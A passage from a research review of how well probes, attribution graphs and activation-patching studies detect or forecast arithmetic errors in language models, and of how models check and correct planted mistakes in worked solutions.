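Much of the early success could come from telling easy problems from hard ones. Qwen3-8B solved 85.1% of the easy problems and 32.1% of the hard ones, so a forecaster that knew only which group a problem came from would already have an AUROC of about 0.77. Within each group, the probe did less well than it did overall:

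| Tokens of working | Easy problems | Hard problems |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.77 | 0.72 |
| 32 | 0.84 | 0.76 |

These figures are a better guide to what the probe adds, and they suggest that the forecast improves over the first few dozen tokens. However, problems within each group still differ in difficulty. David's best baseline, which combined the model's uncertainty about the next token with the length of the working so far, reached only 0.59, but it didn't include problem difficulty.

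David also stopped every answer at 512 tokens, so some answers marked wrong may have been unfinished. A probe could then score well by predicting which answers would be long. Kirin (2026), in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, found that such limits can matter a great deal. With a limit of 224 tokens, 60.6% of a model's answers to school word problems counted as correct. With 448 tokens, 94.2% of the answers that gave a readable result were correct.

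### Adding difficulty to the baseline

Kirin's study has the most thorough controls. It uses Ouro-RLTT, a looped model with 2.6 billion parameters that runs the same 48 layers four times for every token. Besides word problems, Kirin used a logic task in which the model reads facts and if-then rules, then chooses whether they prove a statement, disprove it or leave it open. Questions are harder when the model has to apply more rules.

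At first, the probe read everything up to the model's final answer line. But in the logic task, 56% of the answers stated the correct conclusion before that line, so the probe could have been checking an answer instead of forecasting one. Kirin then read only a fixed number of tokens from the start of the working and left out answers that had already stated a conclusion. Fixing the number of tokens also prevents the probe from using answer length to make its forecast.

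The table compares the AUROC of a baseline with that of the hidden states. Token confidence is based on the probabilities of the tokens the model chose.

| Test | Baseline includes | Baseline | Hidden states | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word problems, up to the final-answer line | Length, token confidence | 0.731 | 0.745 | 0.797 |
| Logic, first 48 tokens | Token confidence | 0.515 | 0.758 | 0.758 |
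| Harder logic questions, first 48 tokens | Token confidence, question features | 0.681 | 0.683 | 0.734 |
| Word problems, first 96 tokens | Token confidence, problem features | 0.620 | 0.632 | 0.678 |

The hidden states seem to add a great deal in the second row, where the baseline contains nothing about difficulty. For the harder logic questions, Kirin added six features to the baseline, including the length of the question, the number of rules needed and which option was correct. The baseline then did as well as the hidden states. Combining the two raised the AUROC by 0.053, with a 95% interval from −0.006 to 0.109, so the gain could be zero. With token confidence alone as the baseline, the gain on the same questions was 0.153. Kirin also changed how the probe combines its inputs, which may explain some of the difference. Early forecasts on word problems showed a similar gain of 0.059,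 with an interval that also includes zero.

Forecasts from the question alone did no better. Adding the hidden state at the end of the prompt to the question features improved the forecasts by 0.026 on the harder logic questions and 0.012 on the word problems, but both intervals include zero.

Despite these results, the signal may sometimes reflect more than difficulty. In *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*, Di Cicco (2026) predicted whether a model's code would pass its tests, with an AUROC of 0.881. Removing the linear effect of prompt length lowered this only to 0.842, and length alone gave 0.657. But prompt length is a crude measure of difficulty. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) recommends a broader baseline that includes the prompt's topic and keywords, and notes that most probing studies have no such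 control.

### Two answers to the same question

A stricter test compares a right and a wrong answer to the same question, so that difficulty can't explain the difference. *A Heckler in the Hidden State* (2026) describes a probe that builds in this comparison. The method subtracts the average hidden state of all attempts at a problem from each attempt's hidden state, which removes whatever the attempts have in common. It also puts all attempts at a problem in the same set, either training or test.

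Kirin sampled four answers to each of the harder logic questions. The probe scored the right answer above the wrong one in 74% of 73 test pairs (95% interval, 64% to 83%). The baseline did so in 52%, close to guessing. This is the study's best evidence that an early forecast can reflect more than a question's difficulty.

However, much of the forecast seems to depend on when the model gives its answer. In most pairs, the wrong answer came earlier. Across all 237 pairs, the probe chose correctly in 76% of those where the wrong answer came earlier, but in only 52% of the others. It may mostly detect signs that an answer will come early. The hidden states also weren't necessary, because a simple classifier that read the text of the same 48 tokens got 75% of the test pairs right.

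The result hasn't yet held up elsewhere. The probe chose correctly in 53% of 253 word-problem pairs and, on another version of the model, in 57% of 102 logic pairs. Both intervals include 50%, the rate expected by chance.

### A risky sum or an actual error

Difficulty could also explain forecasts for sums. The carry potential depends only on the operands, and carry errors are most common when it is close to a whole number. A probe could do well just by recognising these cases, even if the hidden state contained no information about whether the model had got a particular carry wrong.

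Under the noise formula, with s = 0.05 and evenly spread potentials, a forecaster that knew only the carry potential would have an AUROC of about 0.96 and be more accurate than the correctness probe of Wen and colleagues. The formula describes real errors imperfectly, so a real forecaster would probably do less well, but information about risk might still be enough to explain the probe's score.

The same applies to a forecast for a whole sum. If each close carry is a separate chance to fail, as in the simple model of Bie and colleagues, counting close carries would help predict which sums fail. But the count couldn't distinguish between two sums with the same number of close carries.

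Forecasting errors from the question alone requires the right measure of risk. *Tokenization counts* (2024) found no clear relation between accuracy and the total number of carries, which seems an obvious measure. Errors depended instead on how the digits were grouped into tokens. When digits were grouped from the left, the model always got the fourth digit wrong if the answer had more digits than the numbers being added. A probe could forecast that error perfectly by detecting the extra digit.

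The detectors of Sun and colleagues stayed near chance in the early layers, where the operands are already readable, so they probably don't read the risk of error directly from the operands. But the model needs several steps to get from the operands to the carry potential and its distance from a whole number, and a probe may be able to read the risk only after the model has completed most of them.

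### Comparing equally risky sums

Sampling several answers to the same sum, as Kirin did with logic questions, would work only if the model wrote out its steps, because the samples would contain different text. If the model answers directly, every sample has the same text before the first digit and therefore the same hidden state, so a probe must give them all the same score. The samples differ only because the software picks the digit at random according to the token probabilities. Later digits have the same problem as long as the samples agree up to that point.

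For direct answers, researchers would have to compare different addition problems with the same risk of error. They could create these by swapping digits between the operands within a column. Suppose a model starts its answer to 145 + 254 with 4 instead of 3. Swapping the tens digits gives 155 + 244. Both problems have the same column sums, carry potentials and answer, 399. If the model gets the new problem right, the carry potential can't explain the difference. A problem with three ten-digit numbers has up to 6¹⁰ (about 60 million) such arrangements.

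The test could then proceed as follows:

1. Find a sum in which the model writes a wrong digit, and rearrange its digits until the model gets that digit right. The earlier digits of the answer must be correct in both versions.
2. Record the hidden state just before that digit in both versions.
3. Train a correctness probe on some of these pairs and test it on pairs made from other sums.
4. Count how often the probe gives the right version the higher score.
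5. Do the same with the model's own token probabilities, such as the probability of the digit it chose or the gap between its two likeliest digits.

A probe that reads only the carry potential would score 50%. A higher score would show that the hidden state contains information about the error itself. If the token probabilities predicted errors equally well, there would be little reason to use a probe, since any software that runs the model already has those probabilities.

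Multiplication needs different pairs, because the errors that Bolton and colleagues studied don't follow the carry potential. Pairs that reverse the operands would work, since 47 × 86 and 86 × 47 have the same answer and the same column totals. Their data contain both orders of every pair of two-digit numbers but record only the written answers, so researchers would have to run the models again to record the hidden states.

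As of December 2026, no published study appears to compare sums with the same carry potential, or several sampled answers to one sum, in this way. The test for addition wouldn't need an unusually large data set. Wen and colleagues found 705 errors at the fifth digit alone, and 705 pairs would give a margin of error of about four percentage points.

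## Arithmetic errors inside written-out reasoning

Models make far fewer arithmetic mistakes when they write out their working, but one wrong sum can still spoil a long solution. Detectors trained on isolated sums also work on written solutions if the model writes each step as an equation, but they do noticeably worse when the sums appear in ordinary prose. Many wrong solutions contain no false sums, so an arithmetic detector would miss them.

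### Sums inside word problems

Sun and colleagues tested their detectors on school word problems from GSM8K that need only addition. They used Claude 3.7 Sonnet to replace the numbers in each question with placeholders, then filled these with random numbers from 100 to 999. One problem asks for the total weight of 771, 611, 505 and 758 pounds of flour. Gemma 2 2B answered 2,745, but the correct total is 2,645.

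Gemma was prompted to write each step as an equation, a+b=c, and did so in 83% of steps. Of those equations, 5.9% were wrong, about four times the error rate on bare sums with the same kind of prompt. Larger numbers probably explain part of the increase, since the running total in the flour problem passes 1,000 at the first step.

The researchers then took one step from each solution, 685 in all, with roughly equal numbers of right and wrong results. They trained the same kinds of probe as before on the hidden state at the equals sign:

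| What the probe predicts | Bare sums | Steps in word problems |
|---|---|---|
| The digit the model writes | about 92% | about 92% (circular probe: 85%) |
| The true digit | over 90% | 80% to 90% |
| Whether the model is right | mostly over 90% | 80% to 90% |

The error detectors stayed near chance until about layer 15 of 26, then improved sharply. Phi-3 showed a similar pattern. The test set had only 137 steps, so a score of 85% has a margin of error of about six percentage points.

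The way the researchers chose the steps may have helped these detectors. If every equation in a solution was correct, they used the first one. Otherwise they used the first wrong one, which could come later. All the correct examples were first steps, while some of the wrong ones were later steps that added a running total to another number. A detector could do better than chance just by recognising a later step.

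The detectors trained only on bare sums are more convincing, because their training data had no later steps to learn from. Without further training, they reached about 85% on the word problems, almost the same as detectors trained on the steps. This result could still be misleading, because a detector might treat an unfamiliar running total as a sign of error. Comparing right and wrong equations at the same position in their solutions would show whether this happens.

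False alarms are a problem here too. At Gemma's error rate on these steps, a detector that is 85% accurate on both right and wrong results would flag nearly three correct results for every error it caught. If false alarms are independent across steps, about 39% of correct three-step solutions would contain at least one.

### From equations to ordinary prose

In a harder test, Sun and colleagues let Gemma write its reasoning as a list that mixed words and calculations. They used another model, GPT-4.1-mini, to find the operands and the result in each step. They then read the hidden state just before the first digit of the result, where there may be no equals sign. They had trained the probes only on bare sums of three- to five-digit numbers, with no prose.

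The best detector, the single MLP, was 72% accurate on data where guessing would score 50%. The other four scored between 61% and 70%. The digit probes help to explain the drop:

| Probe | Digit the model writes | True digit |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 87.0% | 64.1% |
| MLP | 85.5% | 69.0% |
| Circular | 66.3% | 49.3% |
| Linear | 3.1% | 4.5% |

The logistic and MLP probes could still read the digit Gemma was about to write, but they were much worse at finding the true digit. The MLP probe's 69% accuracy on balanced data guarantees only that it found the true digit in at least 38% of the steps Gemma got wrong, compared with about 80% on bare sums. So the loss is mostly in the information that distinguishes a wrong answer from a right one.

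These scores are also slightly inflated, because each is the best result from any layer and the researchers report no separate data for choosing the layer. But GPT-4.1-mini may have misread some steps, which would make the probes look worse than they are, although the researchers checked 20 of its extractions by hand and found them accurate.

*Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* seems to contradict the successful transfer to word problems. The paper tests probes that read the value of a number in the input of Llama 3.2 1B. Probes trained on artificial arithmetic prompts worked well on similar prompts but poorly on natural language, while those trained on natural language worked on both. The natural texts came from eight data sets covering dates and times, arithmetic, medicine and cooking, and the test numbers never appeared in training.

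Both results can hold because Gemma wrote the word-problem steps in almost the same format as the bare sums, and the probes read the hidden state at the same symbol. The surrounding story changed, but the text just before the equals sign hardly did. In free-form reasoning that text changed too, and the detectors got worse, as expected from the Llama result.

The probes also had different tasks. The Llama probe had to choose among 1,000 possible values, so a small shift in the hidden state could easily make it choose the wrong one. An error detector has only two options and may still be accurate after the same shift. The two models also split numbers into tokens differently.

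The choice of layer could matter too. Most of the scores below 80% for the number probes trained on natural language came from a model's first or last layer. In those layers, the information about a number is spread over many features that the model also uses for language. Sun and colleagues' best detector for bare sums reads one of the last layers, where the surrounding text may interfere most. This is uncertain, since reading a number in the input is different from predicting a mistake in a result.

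If the comparison is a good guide, training a detector on free-form reasoning should recover some of the lost accuracy, and the detector might also work on bare sums. Sun and colleagues tested transfer only from bare sums to text, so their 72% figure could reflect a weaker signal in prose, a detector trained on the wrong kind of example, or both.

### Tracing a step as a graph

A probe reads a single hidden state, not the computation that produced it. In *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2026) looked for errors in that computation. They built attribution graphs, which show which parts of the network influenced the model's output and by how much.

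They applied it to Llama 3.1 8B in four stages:

1. They replaced the feed-forward block in each layer with a transcoder, a network trained to produce nearly the same output using 131,072 separate features. Only 128 of these can be active at once, and many correspond to a recognisable concept, such as multiplication.
2. For each reasoning step, they traced influence backwards from the model's output. The nodes of the resulting graph are input tokens, active features and possible output tokens. The connections show how strongly one node affected another.
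3. They kept the parts that carried most of the influence (for example, 80%) and summarised the graph in a list of numbers. These include how many features were active, how strongly, in which layers, and how densely they were connected.
4. They trained a classifier made of many small decision trees to predict from this list whether the step was correct.

The arithmetic test used expressions such as (7 × ((5 + 9) + 7)), with single-digit numbers and three to ten operations. Llama wrote out 155,434 usable steps, of which 1.2% were wrong. A larger model judged each step, and a program checked whether the remaining expression still had the right value. Zhao and colleagues kept a step only if the two agreed, and discarded everything after the first error in a solution.

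They compared the graph method with others that use only the model's output scores or its hidden states. The false-alarm column shows how many correct steps a method would flag if its cut-off were set to catch 95% of the errors:

| Method | AUROC, arithmetic | False alarms, arithmetic | AUROC, word problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution graph | 0.925 | 37% | 0.702 |
| Energy (combines all the output scores) | 0.764 | 74% | 0.626 |
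| Path of the hidden state through the layers | 0.694 | 63% | 0.536 |
| Probability of the likeliest token | 0.619 | 85% | 0.549 |
| MLP probe | 0.544 | 91% | 0.560 |
| Logistic probe | 0.542 | 92% | 0.559 |

The graph method has a clear lead, but the bottom two rows don't show that probes in general are nearly useless. Those probes read the average of the hidden states over the whole step, which mixes the operands, the result and any words in between. Zhao and colleagues also tried probing the last token of the step, which did slightly worse, but they report no probe at the equals sign, where Sun and colleagues found their signal. A fair comparison would test a probe at the equals sign on the same steps.

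Difficulty doesn't seem to fully explain the graph method's lead, because the method stayed ahead when the researchers looked separately at expressions with five, seven and ten operations. But steps within one expression can also differ in difficulty, so some of the signal may come from detecting the harder ones.

The main results use a graph built at the end of the step, after the model has written its result, so they measure how well the method detects errors already made. Zhao and colleagues also built graphs at the end of the previous step, which tests whether the method can predict errors before the model writes them. The AUROC hardly changed on word problems and fell to 0.860 on arithmetic, which was still higher than every other method in the table, although those methods all had access to the finished step.

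The shape of the graph mattered less than the activity of its nodes. Removing the measures of shape, such as density and path length, lowered the AUROC on arithmetic only from 0.925 to 0.909, while removing the measures of how active and influential the features were lowered it to 0.883. A method that skips some of the tracing might therefore use less computation and keep much of the accuracy. The full method takes too much computation for everyday use because it needs a trained transcoder for every layer and a new graph for every step.

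### Transfer between kinds of error

The graph classifier did badly on tasks it hadn't seen. It scored 0.570 on word problems when trained on arithmetic, below the energy method's 0.626, and 0.551 on arithmetic when trained on word problems. A classifier trained on arithmetic, word problems and true-or-false logic did about as well as classifiers trained on a single task, scoring 0.905 on arithmetic and 0.706 on word problems. A single detector can apparently learn several kinds of error, but it needs examples of each.

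Sun and colleagues' detectors transferred much better because adding two numbers is the same operation in a bare sum and in a word problem, and the label depended only on whether the result was correct. Zhao and colleagues counted a step as wrong if it broke the order of operations or misread the problem, even if its arithmetic was right, and such mistakes differ from task to task. Their labels on word problems are probably noisier too, because they come from the judging model alone. On the artificial tasks, where the researchers compared the model's labels with those of human reviewers, the two matched on 84% of steps.

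The graph method caught an order-of-operations error in the expression above. Llama correctly calculated 5 + 9 = 14 but then wrote 7 × 14 = 98, when it should have added 7 to the 14 first. The classifier flagged the step, and the researchers traced the warning to an unusually active multiplication feature in the last layer. When they set this feature to zero and let the model continue, it wrote 14 + 7 = 21 and reached the correct answer, 147.

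The second repair amplified a feature instead of suppressing one. For (−(5 + (4 × 9))), Llama reached 41 and then wrote −1 − 41 = −42, treating the leading minus sign as a subtraction from −1. The classifier's warning pointed to a weak multiplication signal. Amplifying a multiplication feature made the model write the correct step, −1 × 41 = −41.

These interventions are causal evidence that the features influenced the choice of operation. But Zhao and colleagues describe only two successes and don't report how often such repairs fail. In both cases, Llama chose the wrong calculation but got its result right (7 × 14 = 98 and −1 − 41 = −42), so a detector that only checked the result of each equation should have accepted both steps.

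### Carries in written-out column addition

When a model writes out column addition, it can put each carry into words, such as "write down 2, carry 1", and then read it from the text instead of holding it in a hidden state. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* examines this in Olmo-3-7B, an open model with published versions from several stages of training. The probing experiments compare an early version, trained on example answers, with the final version, which also had reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers.

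The researcher trained probes to read the carry into each column in sums of two numbers with two, four or six digits:

| Where the probe reads | Early version | Final version | Always guessing the commoner carry |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of the question | 71.1% | 73.8% | 57.3% |
| Two-thirds through the working | 57.2% | 60.8% | 57.3% |
| Digits of the final answer | 66.9% | 63.0% | 57.0% |

Two-thirds of the way through the written working, the probes barely beat guessing. This doesn't show that the model lacks information about the carries, because that point falls at a different stage in each solution. One solution may have reached the hundreds column while another is still on the tens. There is no reason to expect a probe for a particular carry to succeed when the model isn't using that carry. A better test would read the hidden state just before the model uses each carry.

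The probes were also fairly weak. Each was trained on at most 192 problems, with hidden states of 4,096 numbers, and the percentages are averages over all 32 layers. Probes for the digits of the result scored between 19% and 23%, while always guessing the most common digit would score 25%. The study doesn't compare right and wrong solutions, so it can't show whether a weak carry signal predicts a mistake.

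The final answer also remains unsettled for much of the written reasoning. When the researcher interrupted solutions that would end correctly and asked for an immediate answer, accuracy was often high at the start, fell sharply in the middle and recovered near the end. In a wider set that included failed solutions, at most 19% had reached a stable correct answer by the halfway point. A detector for written addition therefore has a clearer target if it checks the current step instead of predicting the final answer.

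A mistake in the written working can lead a model to a wrong answer on a sum it would otherwise get right. On 100 sums with two- or four-digit numbers, the two versions answered 99% and 98% correctly without any working. For ten of these sums, the early version's written working ended in a wrong answer, although both versions had the right answer when they answered directly. When given this faulty working to continue, the early version repeated the wrong answer on all ten sums and the final version on seven. A forecast from the question could have correctly predicted the direct answer and still missed these errors, because they arose during the working.

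Another experiment tested how much the model relies on the carries it has written. The researcher prevented it from looking back at two passages, the one that produced a carry and the one that used it, and let it finish the sum:

| Passages hidden | Early version, correct answers | Final version, correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92.9% | 92.9% |
| Two random passages | 89.3% | 78.6% |
| The two carry passages | 57.1% | 53.6% |

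Hiding the carry passages did much more damage, but the lost carry can't explain all of it, because hiding them also changed digits in other columns and made the final version less likely to finish normally. Still, the results suggest that the model uses the written text for part of the computation that it must do entirely in its hidden states when it answers directly.

This may also be why changing the hidden states had so little effect. Pushing them along the carry probe's direction did not make the answer with the opposite carry measurably more likely. In another test, the researcher replaced the hidden states of the eight tokens before a column with those from a sum with the opposite carry, but this never produced the predicted answer in 64 trials. In Wen and colleagues' steering test, a push in the last layer did change the digit, but their model answered directly, without writing out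 carries. A detector for written-out addition may therefore need to check the carries in the text as well as the hidden states.

### Wrong answers without a false sum

Even a perfect arithmetic detector would miss solutions that fail for other reasons. Hegde (2026), in *Detection Is Not Enough*, measured how often this happens with LLaMA-2-7B-chat, which solved 27.8% of the GSM8K test questions at its first attempt. Software extracted every equation from the model's solutions and checked it with computer algebra. Only 32.9% of the failed solutions contained a false equation that the software could locate, while every equation was true in the other 67.1%.

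One question concerns a woman whose ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three, bakes with four and sells the rest for $2 each, so she earns $18. The model wrote:

16 × 3 = 48

48 − 3 = 45

45 − 4 = 41

2 × 41 = 82

All four equations are correct, but multiplying the number of eggs by the number eaten makes no sense. A detector like Sun and colleagues' checks whether 16 × 3 equals 48, so it should not flag an error here.

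Hegde sorted 1,068 failures on training questions by their main fault:

| Fault | Share of failures |
|---|---|
| Wrong plan, carried out correctly | 23.8% |
| Misread question | 23.7% |
| Calculation error in a good plan | 12.7% |
| Missing step | 10.7% |
| Algebra set up but never solved | 8.8% |
| No clear type | 8.2% |
| Never engaged with the question | 6.8% |
| Answer cut off | 5.2% |

Calculation errors in an otherwise good plan account for only about one failure in eight. That is much lower than the 32.9% with a false equation, presumably because many of those solutions also had another fault. Detecting the false equation in such a solution would be a useful warning, but correcting it wouldn't be enough to fix the answer.

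A detector that looks for bad arithmetic can make a wrong plan seem safe. Hegde trained one on the text of solutions, using signs such as false equations, unused numbers and values with no stated source. Its overall AUROC was 0.741, but it flagged only 12% of wrong plans, compared with 18.3% of correct solutions. The graph method of Zhao and colleagues can catch some wrong plans, as the two repairs show, but it still misses many errors, with an AUROC of 0.702 on word problems.

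Sun and colleagues' results also suggest that arithmetic is often not the main problem. Gemma got 94.1% of its well-formed equations right but solved only 29.6% of the word problems. If each addition had an independent 94.1% chance of being right and nothing else went wrong, a problem would need about 20 additions to lower accuracy to 29.6%, and the flour problem needs only three. Some of the other failures were answers in the wrong format, so they don't all reflect bad reasoning.

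The share of errors that are arithmetic probably varies a lot between models and tasks. LLaMA-2 dates from 2023 and is weak by current standards, and GSM8K mostly uses small numbers. A stronger model might choose the right plan almost every time, so slips in long calculations would make up more of its remaining errors. Hegde's check needs only the written solutions and their correct answers, so researchers could repeat it on a current model without access to its hidden states.

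## Whether the model uses the signal to check itself

A probe can detect many arithmetic errors from a model's hidden states, but the model may not use the same information when it checks a solution. Small models mostly seem to compare the numbers written in the text, in layers where the correct result isn't readable yet. Newer reasoning models, which write out long workings before they answer, often recover from errors that researchers plant in a solution, but much less often from their own.

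### Planting an error in a word problem

In *The Validation Gap*, Bertolazzi, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) studied how four small models check an addition. Each prompt contained a short word problem and a worked solution, and ended with "The above reasoning is", which the model had to complete with a word such as "valid" or "invalid". The sums all had one-digit operands and a two-digit total, such as 5 + 8 = 13.

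The researchers put a wrong number in the equation ("5 + 8 = 16. Thus, Jane has 13 apples.") or in the final answer ("5 + 8 = 13. Thus, Jane has 16 apples."). In a third version, the same wrong number appeared in both places. They paired each faulty solution with an error-free one, and a model got credit only if it judged both correctly. Always answering "valid" would score 0%, and guessing at random would score 25%.

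| Model | Error in the equation | Error in the final answer | Same error in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 60.5% | 59.0% | 12.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 99.0% | 98.5% | 3.4% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 87.7% | 86.4% | 12.3% |
| Phi-3-Mini (3.8B) | 89.5% | 89.4% | 41.0% |

All four models gave the correct result every time they had to complete the equations themselves, so the low scores in the last column don't come from an inability to add. The model specialised in mathematics was the best at finding a single error but the worst at finding a repeated one.

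### Tracing the verdict with activation patching

Activation patching shows which parts of a model influence its output by copying an activation from one run into another. To test one component, such as an attention head, researchers take three steps:

1. They run the model on the solution with an error and save the component's activation.
2. They run it on the error-free partner, which the model calls "valid".
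3. They run it on the error-free solution again, but replace the component's activation with the saved one.

If the third run moves the output towards "invalid", the component influences the verdict.

Even the smallest of these models has about 85,000 connections between components at each token position, too many to test one by one. Bertolazzi and colleagues therefore used a linear approximation called edge attribution patching. It measures how strongly the verdict responds to a tiny change in an activation, then multiplies this slope by the full difference between the two runs:

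estimated effect ≈ (z_error − z_correct) · ∂P/∂z

Here z is the activation in each run, P is the gap between the output scores for "invalid" and "valid", and ∂P/∂z is the slope of P with respect to z, computed on the error-free solution. All connections can be estimated at once with two ordinary runs and one backward pass, the step that computes slopes during training. The approximation can be wrong if the slope changes a lot between the two activations.

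The researchers ranked the connections by estimated effect and added them to a circuit until it reproduced the model's verdicts almost exactly, as measured by the average gap in output scores. This took 100 to 900 connections, less than 0.1% of the total. Most of those in the circuit were in the middle layers, at the position of the final answer. The circuits for the two kinds of single error overlapped heavily.

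These circuits come only from solutions that the models judged correctly. Zhang and colleagues found that a circuit can match a model's successes but not its errors. The repeated errors are therefore a useful test of whether these circuits also explain why checking fails.

### Attention heads that compare digits

The circuits contain what Bertolazzi and colleagues call consistency heads. An attention head gives each earlier token a weight, which determines how much information it takes from that token. When a consistency head processes a digit of the final answer, it gives a high weight to the corresponding digit in the equation if the two match. All the totals lie between 10 and 19, so the first digits always match and only the second can reveal an error. The models also have heads that give high weights to digits that differ.

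This comparison works when one number is 16 and the other is 13. It fails for "5 + 8 = 16. Thus, Jane has 16 apples." because it doesn't involve 5 + 8, and the two numbers it does compare match, as they do in a correct solution.

To test whether these heads control the verdict, the researchers gave the models solutions with a repeated error. They replaced the attention weights of a few consistency heads with weights from a solution where only the equation was wrong. The models then detected far more of the repeated errors. The researchers changed six heads in Qwen2.5-1.5B and only two in its math version.

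However, the researchers also multiplied the copied weights by 3.1 to 3.4. An attention head's weights normally add up to 1, so this signal is much stronger than a head could usually produce. The experiment shows that consistency heads can control the verdict, but it may exaggerate their normal influence.

### Checking before the result is ready

Bertolazzi and colleagues argue that the models compute the correct sum, 13, too late to compare it with the written 16. The circuits that compute the sum are mostly in higher layers, and in Qwen2.5-1.5B, linear probes could read the correct result only there. The consistency heads they patched are in layers 12 and 13 of 28.

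An attention head can read only the representations of earlier tokens at its own layer. A head in layer 12 therefore can't use a result that first appears at an earlier token in a higher layer, even if the model has already finished processing that token. The researchers call this a structural dissociation between computing and checking.

The researchers tested this explanation by supplying the result at an earlier layer. Qwen splits 16 into two tokens, 1 and 6. At the 1, the model predicts the next digit, so a late hidden state there should contain the correct digit, 3. They took this state from layer 22 and added it to the layer-1 state at the next token, the written 6. This gave the checking layers access to both digits.

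This raised Qwen2.5-1.5B's detection of repeated errors from 12% to roughly 93%. The model also had to accept the error-free solutions, so a general shift towards answering "invalid" can't explain the gain. Its accuracy on errors in the equation alone didn't fall much. Qwen2.5-Math and Phi-3 also improved significantly, but Llama gained less.

This finding is good evidence that these models can use the correct result for checking if they have it early enough, but it doesn't prove that timing is the only obstacle. Heads in higher layers could in principle compare the written digit with the computed one, but the models apparently haven't learned to rely on this. A further test would be to add a late state from a different sum. If the model compares digits, it should reject a correct equation.

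The explanation only partly fits the differences between models. Phi-3, whose middle layers already contain some information about the correct result, found more repeated errors than any other model. But probes also had moderate success in the middle layers of Qwen2.5-Math, which found the fewest.

The biggest limitation is that the researchers planted all the errors, in sums that the models could do perfectly. When a model makes its own mistake, its late hidden state may favour the wrong digit, and copying that state to an early layer could make the mistake look correct. The experiment also doesn't test whether models use the correctness signal that probes detect. That signal may come too late for the model to use, since Sun and colleagues' best detector read layer 25 of 26 in Gemma.

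### Whether the dissociation holds in larger models

Late computation, one half of the dissociation, appears in some larger models. *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* (2026) examined how deep in the network five models commit to an answer, using 48 plain arithmetic cases for each. The Phi, Llama and Qwen models and Mistral-Small-24B committed late in every case, most often in the final layer. Gemma-3-27B committed late in only 22 cases, and its median commitment point was 8% of the way through the network. The study doesn't show where these models check a sum.

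The best evidence on checking comes from a different task. In *The Geometry of Self-Verification in a Task-Specific Reasoning Model*, Lee, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-3B to solve number puzzles, such as making 28 from 20, 14 and 40. The model tries different calculations and labels each one as a success or a failure. They found attention heads that attend to the target number in the question. Disabling three of these heads, all in layer 17 of 36, almost always stopped the model from recognising a correct solution, so it kept searching.

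These heads resemble consistency heads because they compare two written numbers. Such a comparison can show that a result equals the target without showing that the model calculated the result correctly. Lee and colleagues warn that checks against general knowledge, with no target in the text, may work differently.

They also studied DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a larger model trained on the output of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. Disabling 351 of its heads usually made it reject a correct solution at first, but it then recovered by writing "Wait, 68 - 11 + 5 is 62 so that works." This suggests that the larger model has other ways to check.

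Recalculating in writing could overcome the timing problem. Once a model has written its own result, that number is a token available from the first layer, so writing it could have the same effect as the layer-22 intervention. A larger model might therefore find an error in its working even if its internal computing and checking are still separate.

As of December 2026, no published study appears to have located both where a larger model computes sums and where it checks them. The repeated-error test would be a good start. *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?* (2026) tests AI judges with a similar edit, which replaces the correct final value everywhere in a solution with the same wrong number. Researchers would also have to test models that give a verdict without writing out their work, to separate an internal check from a written one.

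### How newer models handle planted errors

Larger models do cope much better with errors in a solution. Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026), in *Fragile Thoughts*, gave 13 models the beginning of a solution to a school word problem and asked them to finish it. In one version, the last equation was wrong. Each model received 100 problems, and a selection of the results shows how often it reached the correct final answer:

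| Model | Correct beginning | Beginning with a wrong equation |
|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3B | 80% | 22% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 95% | 39% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 96% | 61% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 98% | 73% |
| GPT-5.2 | 99% | 92% |
| Qwen3-235B | 99% | 96% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 97% | 98% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98% | 99% |

In one example, GPT-4o-mini accepted 42 + 14 = 54 and used it in the rest of its answer. Gemini 3 Flash corrected 40 − 7 = 89 and called it a typo. Many of the planted errors were as obvious as this one, but when models make their own mistakes in long sums, the answer is usually off by one. The best scores may therefore not hold for realistic mistakes.

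The models could also treat the faulty beginning as someone else's work. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, tested how much this matters by placing the same error either in the user's message or in the model's own reply. The blind spot measures how much less often a model reaches the correct answer when the error appears to be its own:

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy after its "own" error) / (accuracy after the user's error)

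In 14 models without reasoning training, the blind spot averaged 64.5%. In reasoning models, it was small or negative. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the average blind spot by 89.3%, which suggests that the models without reasoning training can often fix an error but don't start looking for it on their own. For example, with its reasoning mode off, Qwen3-14B reached the correct answer in 11.7% of cases, and in 86.8% when "Wait" was added. With reasoning on, it reached the correct answer in 84.3%.

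Tsui links this to training data, because ordinary training examples contain almost no self-corrections, while examples for reasoning models contain many. Training Llama 3.1 8B on 5,306 examples from a reasoning data set reduced its blind spot by 76%. Training on flawed solutions can also help, though perhaps only slightly. In *Can Large Language Models Improve Accuracy on Mathematical Tasks Using Flawed Thinking?* by Amjith, Dusad and colleagues (2025), a version of Qwen3-4B trained this way solved 24% of competition problems that began with an error, compared with 19% for the comparison model.

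### Planted errors and the model's own

Reasoning models sometimes correct an error without mentioning it. In *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) inserted arithmetic errors into the working of four open models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. In one case, the planted error 3 + 4 = 6 led to a total of $20 in the working, but the model still answered $18, which was correct.

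On school word problems, the three DeepSeek-R1 distilled models recovered silently like this in 55% to 78% of cases and corrected their working in less than 6%. Qwen3-4B corrected its working more often, in 42.7% of cases, and recovered silently in 20.1%.

Silent recovery could mean that the model detected the error, or that it solved the problem again without using its earlier working. Phan and colleagues tested the second explanation by hiding the question, so that the model had only the faulty working. Some silent recovery remained, which suggests that solving the problem again isn't the whole explanation.

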